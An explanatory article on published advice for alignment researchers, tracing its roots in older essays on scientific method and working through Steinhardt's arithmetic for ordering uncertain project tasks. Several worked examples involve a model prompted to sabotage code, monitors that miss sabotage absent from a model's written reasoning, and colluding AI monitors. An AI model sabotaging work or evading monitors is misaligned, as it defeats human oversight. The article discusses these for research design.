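# Written advice on how to do alignment research

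## What is this advice, and why do researchers write it down?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. The field is young and preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on what the problem is or what would count as progress on it. Since the end of the 2010s, some of its experienced researchers have published advice on how they work, in field guides, essays, lists of tips, career guides and recordings of working sessions. The advice is more about process than findings. It covers how to choose a project, which experiment to run first, how long to stay with an idea that keeps failing, and how to find out that a pleasing result is false. It is mostly for newcomers, many of whom have nobody to ask.

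### Three ways of working

Alignment researchers do quite different things all day, and much of the variety in the advice comes from that.

Some alignment researchers do empirical work, which means they run experiments on existing models, mostly large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists several topics in this field. One is chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes out is what led to its answer. Another is model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. A first experiment in Perez's style can be a single message to a chatbot.

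Others do conceptual alignment research, using argument, definition and mathematics, often to study systems that do not exist yet. For instance, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has worked on embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. Researchers can't solve this problem by querying a current model overnight.

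Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally, by examining and altering its activations (the numbers it produces as it runs) and its weights (the numbers set by training). For example, a researcher might record a model's activations while it reads cheerful sentences and while it reads gloomy ones, subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one, add the difference to the activations while the model writes, and check whether the writing becomes cheerful.

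The feedback loop matters most for advice. This is the path from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result, and when it is short, researchers can quickly find and correct their mistakes. Perez wants the experiments his collaborators run often to finish within about 16 hours, so that they can start one in the evening and read the result in the morning. When experiments are this quick, it makes sense to advise running many of them. In his rough scoring of what makes a good collaborator, Perez gives 45% of the weight to implementation speed and 10% to high-level direction, though he adjusts the weights for a person's role.

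That advice is of little use to someone working on embedded agency. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) says theoretical researchers (his term for the conceptual side) need unusually good habits of judgment because they get no feedback loop from reality. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related argument, that people can evaluate alignment research far more easily when they can check it by experiment or formal methods. Without either check, a researcher has to rely on counterexamples and on colleagues who do not follow the argument. So MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* is largely about thinking and talking. It tells readers to write down what confuses them, restate a claim until it is definitely true or false, and hold conversations in which one person tries to explain an idea and one other person tries to understand it.

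Mechanistic interpretability is an experimental science too, and its feedback loops can be as short as minutes. But its product is an explanation of what happens inside a network, and a wrong explanation can fit a handful of experiments rather well. Neel Nanda, who was leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind when he wrote most of his advice, therefore puts scepticism towards one's own results first on his list. In *My Research Process* (2025), he warns that many research insights will be false by default and that a researcher must actively work against bias. Perez states that his criteria leave interpretability out, while Nanda writes for interpretability researchers and only hopes that his account carries over to other empirical sciences with short feedback loops.

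### Why newcomers turn to a text

People usually learn research from a supervisor, as the guide writers acknowledge. Rogers-Smith calls mentorship from a great researcher the most important thing for anyone who wants to lead projects. But mentors are scarce. When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked Nanda how he had achieved so much in four years, he answered that interpretability had been tiny when he joined and that people in a small, fast-growing field quickly become some of the most experienced. This also means that the field has few veterans, and some of them are only a few years ahead of the people asking for help.

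Applicants to top doctoral programmes in machine learning need research experience before they can get formal training in research. Rogers-Smith estimated in 2022 that a decent shot at a top-20 programme took, very roughly, one first-author workshop paper and one conference paper as about third author. People also enter the field by other routes. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* encourages strong software engineers to apply for supporting roles in empirical work straight away, even without a background in machine learning. A good number of people teach themselves, though it is hard to say how many. Under Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, for example, a recent graduate setting out alone asks how long to spend choosing a branch of the field before learning the basics of any. Another reader, who is following the same guide step by step,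 keeps public notes titled *Neel Nanda's tutorial* and has written beside one foundational paper that it is too complicated for now.

The reasons given for writing this advice are mostly practical. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (gw, 2024) explains that the vast majority of one-to-one talks with junior people at three conferences had covered parts of the same set of questions, and that the answers did not fit into thirty minutes. Perez collected things he had already told collaborators. Nanda and Smith wrote a short list of prerequisites because, in their view, newcomers wildly overestimate the skills they need and get frightened off. MIRI compares the problem to an iron cube one metre on a side, which weighs about 16,000 pounds. About 150 people could lift that weight together, but only ten or so can get their hands on the cube. MIRI wanted more people to be able to reach the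 problem, and did not want to be the bottleneck or the authority on how to think about it.

Disagreement within the field also increases demand for this advice. A student of organic chemistry can look up which problems are open and roughly which ones matter. In alignment, by contrast, Rogers-Smith reports widespread disagreement about the relative value of different work. He has no strong view himself, so he advises people to start from what they are good at. MIRI's advice goes further, telling readers to stop asking what the field's open questions are and to ask what their own are.

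Either way, the newcomer has to exercise what experienced people call research taste, which generally means trained judgment about which problems, experiments, anomalies and explanations are worth pursuing. Rogers-Smith limits the term to judging whether a research question is worth pursuing. Nanda, in *My Research Process*, applies it to every ambiguous decision in a project, including which experiments will convince people and which will end inconclusively. Taste in this broader sense is harder to teach in writing because it covers many more decisions.

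Some of that judgment is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. A baker, for example, can feel when dough is ready but may have no better way to describe it in a recipe than "knead until ready." People who write research advice have the same problem. One way Nanda (2025) dealt with it in *How I Think About My Research Process* was to give the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of his old posts to work from, and he credits it as co-author for this reason. People may say things aloud about their work that they would not think to write.

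### The main texts

The table below includes *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The essay covers any project with uncertain parts, not alignment in particular, but alignment researchers took it up early. The table also includes *My Research Methodology*, in which Paul Christiano describes his own method. Rogers-Smith holds Christiano up as an example of a researcher able to set a good new agenda. Nanda has posted recordings of himself doing research, as well as essays.

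| Date | Author and text | Form | Written for | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2018 | Steinhardt, *Research as a stochastic decision process* | Essay | Anyone with an uncertain project | Do first what gives the most information per unit of time |
| 2019 | MIRI, *Alignment Research Field Guide* | Field guide | MIRIx groups, outside groups whose basic expenses MIRI helps to cover | Work from one's own questions, alone or in a group |
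| 2021 | Christiano, *My Research Methodology* | Essay | Readers who doubt or wonder about his method | Propose an alignment method, then look for a plausible story in which it fails |
| 2022 | Rogers-Smith, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* | Career guide | People not yet working on alignment | Which roles exist and how to train for each |
| 29 February 2024 | Perez, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* | Tips list | His collaborators, above all junior ones | Get quick results from experiments on language models |
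| 24 June 2024 | gw, *So you want to work on technical AI safety* | Career guide | New and aspiring researchers of an empirical bent | How to get a job in the field |
| 2024 | 80,000 Hours, *AI safety technical research* | Career guide | People weighing the career | Who suits which role |
| From 26 April 2025 | Nanda, four posts beginning with *How I Think About My Research Process* | Essays | Interpretability researchers | Stages of a project, mindsets, research taste, writing papers |
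| 2 September 2025 (last full update) | Nanda, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* | Field guide | Beginners | Learn the basics in a month at most, then learn by doing projects |
| By September 2025 | Nanda, research sessions on video | Recording | Beginners | What small exploratory projects look like in progress |

Sources differ on some of these dates. Rogers-Smith dates Steinhardt's essay to 2019, but it was posted four days before that year began. The date for the 80,000 Hours review comes from a reading list by MAIA, the AI alignment student group at MIT, and may not match the current version because 80,000 Hours revises its reviews. In 2026, seven years after MIRI's guide was published, the AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page still listed it under the name of Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher.

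### How the texts circulate

Few of these texts went through a journal, which is normal for the field. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), which assembled a body of alignment writing, concentrated on one preprint server and the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work, because those two sources held a large portion of everything published. Posts on the Forum also appear on LessWrong, a larger discussion site with a wider readership. Perez's tips appeared on both sites and later in other formats. LessWrong's audio feed of popular and editor-selected posts includes a narration of them, a second podcast has a text-to-speech version, and one of his mentees said in the LessWrong comments that he had used GPT-4 to turn the whole list into flashcards.

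Training programmes also spread this advice. MATS pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors for a project of some months, and Perez offers new researchers and mentors there the ground rules he uses for his own projects. University groups use the texts as coursework. In the last week of its course, MAIA recommends Steinhardt, Christiano, Perez, Nanda and 80,000 Hours, along with John Schulman's 2020 general guide to machine-learning research. It also expects its fellows to be able to describe the stages of an empirical project as exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation. These are nearly the same stages that Nanda had presented a short time earlier as how he thinks about his own process.

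Guides also borrow from and recommend one another. Rogers-Smith says he "straight-up copied stuff" from seven people, including Nanda, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Buck Shlegeris. 80,000 Hours credits Rogers-Smith's article in its review, which Gleave and Shah checked before publication. The *AI safety researcher career review* on the Effective Altruism Forum sends readers who already know the subject to Rogers-Smith's article first. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published an audio edition of the article with minor updates by Adam Jones.

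A reader who finds the same advice in several places should therefore be careful about counting it several times. For example, Steinhardt's principle is to reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate. Rogers-Smith and MAIA recommend his essay, Perez builds his workflow around the principle, and a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum shares it with the remark that many activities there could benefit from it. The others mostly add endorsement, but Perez also adds his experience of using the principle for years on a kind of research that Steinhardt was not describing.

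### What an author can claim

The authors are more modest about their advice than their imperatives suggest. Perez describes some of his tips as opinionated takes on what has helped him and says that researchers succeed in different ways. Nanda offers "a way that has worked for me and others". MIRI's authors write that no research procedure will fit everyone and ask readers to treat their models of group dynamics as true in spirit and false in detail. Rogers-Smith expects to be wrong in places and says some people may think his guide does net harm, for instance by pushing readers towards theory or away from it.

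These disclaimers accurately describe the evidence behind the advice. Steinhardt gives more evidence than most. He made little progress for over a year, adopted his approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also contributed. A before-and-after comparison of one person can't separate the effect of the method from that of another year of experience, and his expectation that readers will at least double their productivity goes well beyond this evidence.

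Selection is also a problem, because people ask successful researchers for advice, and their success may have come from something other than the habits they recommend. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his own success was mostly luck, by which he meant arriving in the right field at the right time and taking the opportunities that came up. If he is right, some researchers with the same habits and worse timing were never asked to write a guide. The habits may still be good, but the author's career is weak evidence for them, and a reader does better to look at the reasons given for each piece of advice.

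Even a sound report of what worked reflects the time it was written. Perez's tips from February 2024 list GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the small, quick models to try things on, and both are now outdated. One reader has since asked, in a comment on the post, whether fast implementation should still get so much weight when anyone with an AI agent can run a batch of experiments from an idea discussed that day. The reader suggested that the hard part is now maintaining a research direction and understanding what the results mean.

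## What did the alignment guides take from older essays on how to do science?

Much of the general advice in the alignment guides is older than alignment research. Scientists in other fields had already written about how to choose a problem and how to stop a favourite idea from misleading them. The five most important of these texts were published between 1964 and 2020.

### Choosing a problem

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, asked in *You and Your Research* (1986) why so few scientists do significant work. His main answer was that most scientists spend their time on problems that they themselves don't think are important. He counted a problem as important only if the researcher has "a reasonable attack" on it. This excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which would each guarantee a Nobel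 Prize, because nobody had any idea how to begin. He set aside Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, to think and talk about where his field was going.

A good problem has to be both valuable and doable. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon plots problems by feasibility, measured by how long the project should take, and interest, meaning how much knowledge it should add. A researcher places every candidate on the plot and crosses out any that another candidate beats on both axes. Suppose project A would take six months and teach a little, B would take three years and teach a lot, and C would take four years and teach less than B. The researcher crosses out C, because B is quicker and more interesting. A and B both stay, because neither beats the other on both axes. Optimisation theorists call the set of remaining candidates the Pareto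 front.

The choice between A and B depends on the researcher. Alon would give a new graduate student the quick project, because early success builds confidence, while someone starting a lab may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects. He thinks interest is personal, and suggests that researchers ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. New members of his lab must spend three months reading, talking and planning before they commit to a problem.

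*Principles of Effective Research* (2004), by the theoretical physicist Michael Nielsen, is more concerned with the researcher's habits. Nielsen mainly argues that researchers have to balance creative work against self-development, and that the pressure to publish makes many of them neglect self-development. He also distinguishes problem-solvers, who work on hard questions that their field has already stated, from problem-creators, who ask a new question or pose an old one differently, often with rather simple techniques. He thinks physics training mostly produces problem-solvers, but that people can choose to become better at creating problems. He still advises starting small, because a beginner who will only attack great problems is like a novice pole vaulter who sets the bar at five metres and learns nothing from each failure.

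John Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), written for newcomers to machine learning, contrasts two kinds of research. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper and thinks of a way to do the same thing better. In goal-driven research, someone picks a new capability and works on whatever stands in the way. Schulman recommends the goal-driven kind to most people, because researchers read the same papers and tend to get the same ideas, while a specific goal leads them to questions others aren't asking. One of his own goals was for a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run from scratch. When a different learning method did strikingly well on Atari games, many people rushed to improve it, but he had already judged it wrong for running. He kept to his own approach, which led to his best-known algorithms. His one restriction on goal-driven research is that the solution should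 be general, because some uninteresting trick could probably reach any particular goal.

### Ruling out explanations

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other sciences. Platt, a biophysicist, put it down mainly to a method that researchers in those fields applied systematically:

1. Think of several alternative hypotheses.
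2. Devise an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.

The researcher then starts again, with new hypotheses that refine whatever is left.

For example, a user might hint at a wrong answer to a question, and a language model might then give that answer. The model may be deferring to the user, or it may not know the right answer. To find out, the researcher can ask the same question many times without the hint. Correct answers would rule out ignorance, while the same wrong answer appearing as often as before would rule out deference. If ignorance is ruled out, the researcher might next test whether the model defers to users in particular or repeats any answer in its input, by putting the wrong answer into the text without attributing it to anybody.

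Platt took the need for several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had observed that people with a single hypothesis grow attached to it, like a parent to a child, and start forcing the facts to fit. Refuting a hypothesis is less of a personal defeat when there are several. Platt recommended spending half an hour to an hour a day writing out the alternatives and the experiments that would distinguish them. He also recommended asking of any theory, including one's own, what experiment could disprove it.

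A teacher who annotated a classroom copy of Platt's paper pointed out that a clean result may also fit a hypothesis nobody has thought of, so the hypothesis that survives a series of good experiments can still be wrong.

### How the advice reached alignment researchers

Hamming's influence is the easiest to trace. One of the rules in alignment researcher John Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* is to tackle "the Hamming Problems" and not avoid them. People regularly ask Wentworth to judge their project ideas, and by far the most common failure he sees is looking for clever ways around the hard parts, usually by proposing to leave them to some future AI and "just" align that.

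*Research Hamming Questions* is an exercise based on questions that Hamming asked the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Labs. He first asked what the important problems of their field were, and a week or so later which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important. The exercise has readers ask themselves similar questions and then consider how somebody with good judgment would answer.

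Nielsen's advice mostly reaches alignment researchers through Schulman's guide, which is on MAIA's reading list. Schulman begins by recommending Hamming and Nielsen and says he will cover similar ground. People in machine learning more broadly share the same texts. Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, recommends all three writers and quotes Hamming's view that researchers should spend at least half their time on presentation.

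It is harder to show that the guide writers borrowed from Platt or Alon. There are resemblances, but people can arrive at sensible advice independently. Platt wanted scientists to get as much information per unit time as possible, which is very close to Steinhardt's principle, and MAIA expects its fellows to prioritise information gain. Platt's paper also describes an earlier example of an overnight experiment like Perez's. Over supper, physicists thought of a way to test whether certain particle reactions respect mirror symmetry, and they had rearranged their apparatus by midnight and had the answer by four in the morning. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* warns junior researchers against planning to think mainly about high-level solutions, much as Nielsen and Alon start beginners on easier problems.

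### Where alignment is different

Hamming and Schulman both assume that people eventually recognize good work. Schulman says that newcomers develop taste by watching which ideas prosper and which ones people forget. In alignment, people may not learn which ideas are good until very late. If someone proposes a way to oversee systems far more capable than people, nobody can see whether it works on such systems until they exist, and by then a failure could be harmful. In the meantime, an idea may prosper because it is easy to publish on or because its author is well regarded.

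Schulman's advice carries over best to alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check. Even there, progress takes a long time to judge. *A model of research skill*, which is about research in general, says that research gives worse feedback than programming or startups. Nielsen's advice is more useful for conceptual work. He tells people to find out what their peers value and what wins prizes, but to form their own standards. He tests his own by imagining that a famous discovery had never won its prize and asking whether he would still be proud to have made it.

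The older authors also had more time than many alignment researchers think they have. Hamming recommends changing fields about every seven years and says the benefit of working with an open office door shows after ten years. The projects Alon describes typically take years. Nielsen wrote as a physicist with a permanent post and no teaching duties for the next few years, and warned that his advice might not suit others. Someone on a MATS project lasting a few months, or someone who expects dangerous AI systems soon, can't spend three months choosing a problem.

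Alon's reason for making his students wait three months before starting work still holds, though. He says that a week spent choosing a problem can save months or years later. Three months is a twelfth of a three-year project, and a twelfth of a three-month project is about a week. Alon forbids his students to start work while they wait, but empirical alignment researchers can use that week to run a few experiments to help them choose, when each takes only an evening. Schulman would try a quick idea with a large potential upside straight away, but he has seen more people fail by switching problems too often than by switching too rarely. People in a hurry probably need that warning more than most.

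The biggest difference is that the older advice assumes researchers already know their field's problems. Platt quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who said that there were only about five ways in which cells could make proteins, so a few experiments would be enough to decide between them. Alignment researchers can't agree on a list like that. In the comments on *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, one reader accepted the rule about Hamming problems and said the community avoids two of them: influencing policy, and writing actual human values by hand into the software that scores an AI's behaviour. Another agreed about policy, but noted that the site was a forum for alignment specifically and doubted that hand-written values would help much.

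Hamming also used the word "important" in two ways. He said that a problem without an attack is not important, but he also said that great scientists keep in mind ten to twenty important problems for which they are still looking for an attack. Someone using the first sense could tell Wentworth that the hardest parts of alignment are, for now, unimportant in the way antigravity is, and someone using the second could reply that people who drop every problem without an attack will never find one. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* partly agrees with both. It presumes that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done and doesn't especially encourage readers to try it, but it offers advice to those who will because so few people work on the important parts.

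Hamming's talk includes a partial solution for researchers who are stuck. He had noticed that scientists who couldn't solve a problem often began to study why they couldn't, and got an important result that way. A researcher with no solution to a hard part of alignment can still work out why the obvious solutions fail, which seems a reasonable attack.

The lack of an agreed list is a bigger problem for Platt's procedure, because it can only separate hypotheses that somebody has written down. It works well for a narrow question, like the one about the wrong hint, but poorly for finding dangers that people have overlooked. Nielsen's advice to problem-creators suits a preparadigmatic field better. He tells them to look for messes, meaning subjects so confused that even the textbooks are hard to follow, because there may still be simplifying ideas to find. Alon's advice to follow one's own interest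 also fits, up to a point. But a project can be fascinating and add to knowledge without making AI safer, which is why many alignment guides also ask for a theory of impact.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing lessons only from people who made it through a selection and overlooking those who did not. Suppose a hundred researchers each spend several years on a long shot, and five succeed. The five give talks and truthfully report that they were bold. Their audiences never hear from the other ninety-five, who were just as bold. To learn whether boldness helps, someone would have to compare the results of all hundred with those of a group of cautious researchers.

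Hamming ran computing machines for the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, where he envied the physicists and wanted to know what separated "those who do and those who might have done". Comparing the two groups is better than studying only successful scientists, but he did it from memory, already knowing who had succeeded, and some of his stories don't support the lesson he draws.

The chemists' table is the best example. One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming in the autumn that the question about important problems had bothered him all summer, though he hadn't changed his research. A couple of months later McCall became head of his department, and he eventually joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard the other chemists mentioned in scientific circles. The question is unlikely to have earned McCall a promotion so soon if his research hadn't changed. Perhaps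 people who would be bothered by such a question all summer tend to do well anyway.

Some of Hamming's other examples have the same weakness. He emphasizes drive, but says that many of his friends at Bell Labs worked as hard as he did or harder and had less to show for it, which he attributes to misapplied effort. He names courage as a mark of successful scientists, but in his story about his colleague Clogston, the courage came after the success. He admits that he can't prove whether open doors cause important work. Accomplished scientists told him the struggle had been worth it, but he never dared to ask the others, and he called his sample biased.

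Hamming's best argument against luck is that people like Einstein and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did several great things each. Platt makes the same argument about Pasteur. Repeated success is good evidence of something other than luck, but that could be talent, colleagues or the opportunities that follow a first success, which are harder for a reader to copy than a habit. When someone in the audience brought up the circumstances that had taken Hamming to Los Alamos and Bell Labs, he conceded some luck and said that he didn't know "the alternate branches", meaning how his life would otherwise have gone, which is true of anyone who gives career advice.

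Platt's argument has the same problem at the level of whole fields. He attributed the rapid progress of two sciences to their method, but researchers in other fields may have reasoned just as carefully about harder subjects. The alignment guides have this problem too. *A model of research skill* draws on interviews with people who had done good research, and Perez lists criteria that his strong collaborators tend to meet. Readers can't learn from that list how many weaker collaborators also meet the criteria.

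Some of the advice is sound no matter who gave it. An experiment that would come out the same under either of two hypotheses can't tell them apart, and that would be true even if molecular biology had gone nowhere. Hamming reports that Darwin wrote down evidence against his beliefs because he would otherwise forget it, and readers can find out whether their own memories work that way. They can also check Schulman's advice about follow-through. Schulman writes in a notebook every day and reviews it every week or two, and a reader who does the same can see after a few months how much time went into finished projects and how much into ones dropped for a newer idea. Hamming's claim about working with an open door rests only on his own impression.

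## In what order should a researcher tackle the uncertain parts of a project?

Many projects have several parts that all have to work. A proof may need three intermediate results, and an experiment may need a dataset, a trained model and a measurement that other people will believe. Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* describes research as a series of choices in which each action takes time and gives information that the researcher can't predict. He recommends doing whatever is most informative per unit of time, and much of the essay explains how to work out which part that is.

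### Easiest first and hardest first

Steinhardt used to start with the easiest part of a project and work up to the hardest, but he often hit an obstacle in the hard part that made him scrap the whole plan. He couldn't just swap in a different hard part, so most of the easy work was wasted. Starting with the easy parts is tempting because the researcher already knows what to do and gets some practice before the difficult ones. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, which retells Steinhardt's essay for a business audience, adds that an easy start helps against procrastination.

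Starting with the hardest part avoids that, but a task may seem hard because it is slow or because it is likely to fail. Suppose one part is a long, fiddly calculation of a kind the researcher has done many times. It will take 12 hours and has a 90% chance of working. Another part is new to the researcher and has a 65% chance of working, but takes only 2 hours. Many people would call the calculation harder, but a researcher who does it first may spend 12 hours on it and then find that the 2-hour part doesn't work. On average, the researcher spends 13.8 hours before the project finishes or fails if they start with the calculation, and 9.8 hours if they start with the new part.

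If every part of a project works, the order makes no difference, because the researcher has to do all the parts anyway. A good order saves work only when a project fails, and people don't like to think about failure when they are planning. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's link post about the essay, one reader says that even smart people shy away, often without realising it, from the part of a project that could show they are doing the wrong thing.

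### Two calculations that disagree

In Steinhardt's main example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task takes 240 minutes and has a 40% chance. He gives two ways to decide between them.

The first assumes that the researcher learns whether a task has worked only after finishing it. If the easy task comes first and fails, the researcher saves the 240 minutes that the hard one would have taken. This happens 10% of the time, so the average saving is 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. If the hard task comes first, the average saving is 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore go first, though the difference is small. If the hard task took two hours, or the easy one had a 95% chance of success, the hard task should go first.

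The second method treats failure as a Poisson process, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute stays the same however long the researcher has been working. With a failure rate of r per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes without failing is e^(−rt). Setting that equal to the task's chance of success, p, gives r = −ln(p)/t. Under this method, the researcher starts with the task that has the highest rate, which is now the hard one.

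| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 40% |
| Time to complete | 30 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Average saving from doing it first, if failure shows only at the end | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Failure rate, if failure can show at any minute | 0.0035 a minute | 0.0038 a minute |
| Average time spent on it, if failure can show at any minute | 28 minutes | 157 minutes |

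The order flips because the hard task takes much less time to try under the second method. A failed hard task always takes 240 minutes under the first method, but only about 102 minutes on average under the second, because the researcher can stop as soon as it fails. The second method shortens the easy task only slightly, because that task was already short and rarely fails.

Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice. A proof can fail at any point, while an overnight experiment may show no sign of trouble until morning. Commoncog suggests estimating how long it would take to hit a blocker, which in programming may be an hour of reading or half a day of building a prototype. The site's author disowned the post in October 2023 because investing ideas often don't suit career decisions, but that objection doesn't affect the arithmetic.

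In this example the order hardly matters. The better order saves 6 minutes out of about 250 under the first method and less than 2 out of about 170 under the second. When the difference is this small, it isn't worth arguing about which task to do first.

### Sorting more than two tasks

Steinhardt says the first method quickly becomes impractical for longer projects, because the researcher would have to compare every possible ordering. Ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. He recommends the failure rate partly because it only requires sorting a list.

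The first method also reduces to sorting a list, though. Take any ordering and look at two neighbouring tasks, A and B. Swapping them doesn't affect the tasks before them. It doesn't affect the later ones either, because the researcher gets to those only if both A and B succeed, whichever came first. So only the time spent on the pair can change:

- With A first, the average is t(A) + p(A) × t(B).
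- With B first, it is t(B) + p(B) × t(A).

A little algebra shows that A should go first when its chance of failure divided by its time, (1 − p(A))/t(A), is larger than the same ratio for B, (1 − p(B))/t(B). Swapping any two neighbouring tasks that are in the wrong order saves time, so the best order for the whole list runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. In Steinhardt's example the ratios are 0.0033 for the easy task and 0.0025 for the hard one, so the easy task should go first, which agrees with his first calculation.

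Industrial engineers found this rule around 1960. Grieshop (1972) recounts in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* that Price asked in 1959 for the cheapest order in which to test an item that inspectors reject as soon as it fails one test. Price proposed calculating the cost of every sequence, and Mitten then proved that sorting the tests by a ratio was enough. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of later research, gives the same rule for any system that works only if all its parts work.

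Grieshop also describes an extension by Miller, who was studying army training courses in which a recruit could retake a failed test. Miller divided each stage's chance of failure by its expected cost. Applied to research, this shows that Steinhardt's two methods both divide a task's chance of failure by the average time the researcher will spend on it, and differ only in how soon they assume a failure would show. If failure shows only at the end, the average is the full length of the task. If it can show at any minute, the average is shorter, and the ratio exactly equals Steinhardt's failure rate. For the hard task, the average is 157 minutes, and 0.6 divided by 157 is 0.0038.

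The rule matters more when the parts of a project are less alike. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model can spot sabotage in code that a larger model writes. The project needs a realistic set of coding tasks (10 hours, 80% chance of working), a prompt that gets the larger model to sabotage code (2 hours, 50%) and a monitor that can follow the code (5 hours, 70%). Working from the safest part to the riskiest, which means tasks, then monitor, then prompt, takes about 15 hours on average. Sorting by chance of failure per hour, highest first, reverses that order and cuts the average to 8 hours.

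### De-risking

Steinhardt thinks sorting tasks should make research two or three times as efficient. His two examples show smaller gains, but they have only two tasks each, and the gain in the monitoring project is close to a factor of two. He expects a much larger gain from trying to learn about each task instead of trying to complete it. He calls this de-risking, which means finding out with little effort whether a part of a project can work before putting a lot of work into it. His basic pattern is to de-risk every part as far as possible before doing the work properly.

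Suppose again that failure on the hard task in his example shows only at the end, but that a 20-minute check would catch two thirds of the failures and never reject a task that was going to work. Doing the check first, then the easy task, then the hard one cuts the average time from 246 minutes to about 168. That is 13 times the saving from putting the two tasks in the better order.

De-risking also helps when one task has to come before another. A researcher has to prepare a new dataset before training a model on it, even if the preparation takes longer. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples, reading some of them by hand and computing a few summary statistics. If four datasets in a row turn out to be unsuitable, the researcher has lost little time and has learned that there may be no suitable one.

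The essay recommends several other ways to get information early:

- **Ceilings.** A ceiling is an upper limit on how well a system could perform. To estimate one, the researcher replaces a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by looking at the answers. If the system does badly even then, building the real component won't save it. Cheating is less useful on the component that is the main source of doubt, and there it may be better to cheat on everything else.
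- **Baselines.** A baseline is the performance of a simple or off-the-shelf method. Complicated methods often do worse than simple ones, so this is worth checking early. If the simple method catches 80% of sabotage and the ceiling is 85%, a clever method has at most five points to gain.
- **Brute force.** When a slow solution is easy to write and a fast one is difficult, the slow one lets the rest of the project go ahead. It also helps with debugging later, because the two should give the same output.
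- **Simulations and counterexamples.** Before trying to prove something, the researcher can test it on small cases by computer. A counterexample to the main claim means giving up or making stronger assumptions, and a counterexample to an intermediate step rules out any proof that goes through it.

Counterexamples can also be less direct. Suppose someone is trying to prove that two AI systems monitoring each other will always report misbehaviour, and no step of the argument uses the assumption that they can't communicate. If the claim is false for systems that can communicate, the argument must contain a mistake, because it would prove the claim for those systems too. The researcher can find that out without checking the proof line by line.

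It is harder to decide when to build tools such as scripts for launching experiments. Building them early speeds up all the work that follows, but a researcher who waits has a better idea of what the tools should do. Steinhardt presents this as a trade-off and doesn't settle it.

### Ruling out whole approaches

Steinhardt also compares research to a search through a branching tree. If a plan has three steps and ten ways to try each one, there are 1,000 combinations. If the researcher can test each step separately, there are only 30 things to try, but Steinhardt finds that steps usually interact. An experiment may show nothing until three parts of the set-up are right at the same time.

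This is why Steinhardt recommends ruling out whole approaches and not just particular versions of them. When an experiment fails, people tend to conclude that they tried X and it didn't work, when often they tried something like a thousandth of the possible versions of X. So he always asks why it failed, and for the same reason he cares less than most people about publishing unexplained failures. For example, someone may try ten prompts for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and catch no sabotage with any of them. If they then read the reasoning and find that it never mentions the sabotage, no prompt will help, and they can drop the whole approach for that model.

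He once spent months on several approaches to a problem before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had the data to see this within a couple of weeks. Compared with the people he knows, he now tries harder and earlier to show that his own ideas can't work. He says he usually runs short of ideas before he runs short of time to implement them.

He doesn't rule out an approach just because he feels it won't work or has lost enthusiasm after a few failures. He treats pessimism as a good reason to look for an argument that the approach is doomed, and if he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

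When several approaches remain and any one would be enough, the researcher should try them in order of chance of success per hour, highest first. Lazorick and Minder, in *A Least Cost Searching Sequence* (1964), did this for librarians looking up book details in five reference sources. The Library of Congress catalogue was the most likely to have the answer, at 72%, but it also took the longest to search, so they put it last. They estimated that the new order would allow 27% more searches a year.

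### Where the rule is weak

Steinhardt says his numbers are completely made up and that people can't estimate such things well. He sorts chances of success into rough buckets. His time estimates are better, with an average error of about 30%. He thinks others can improve within a few weeks by writing down an estimate for each task and then the actual time.

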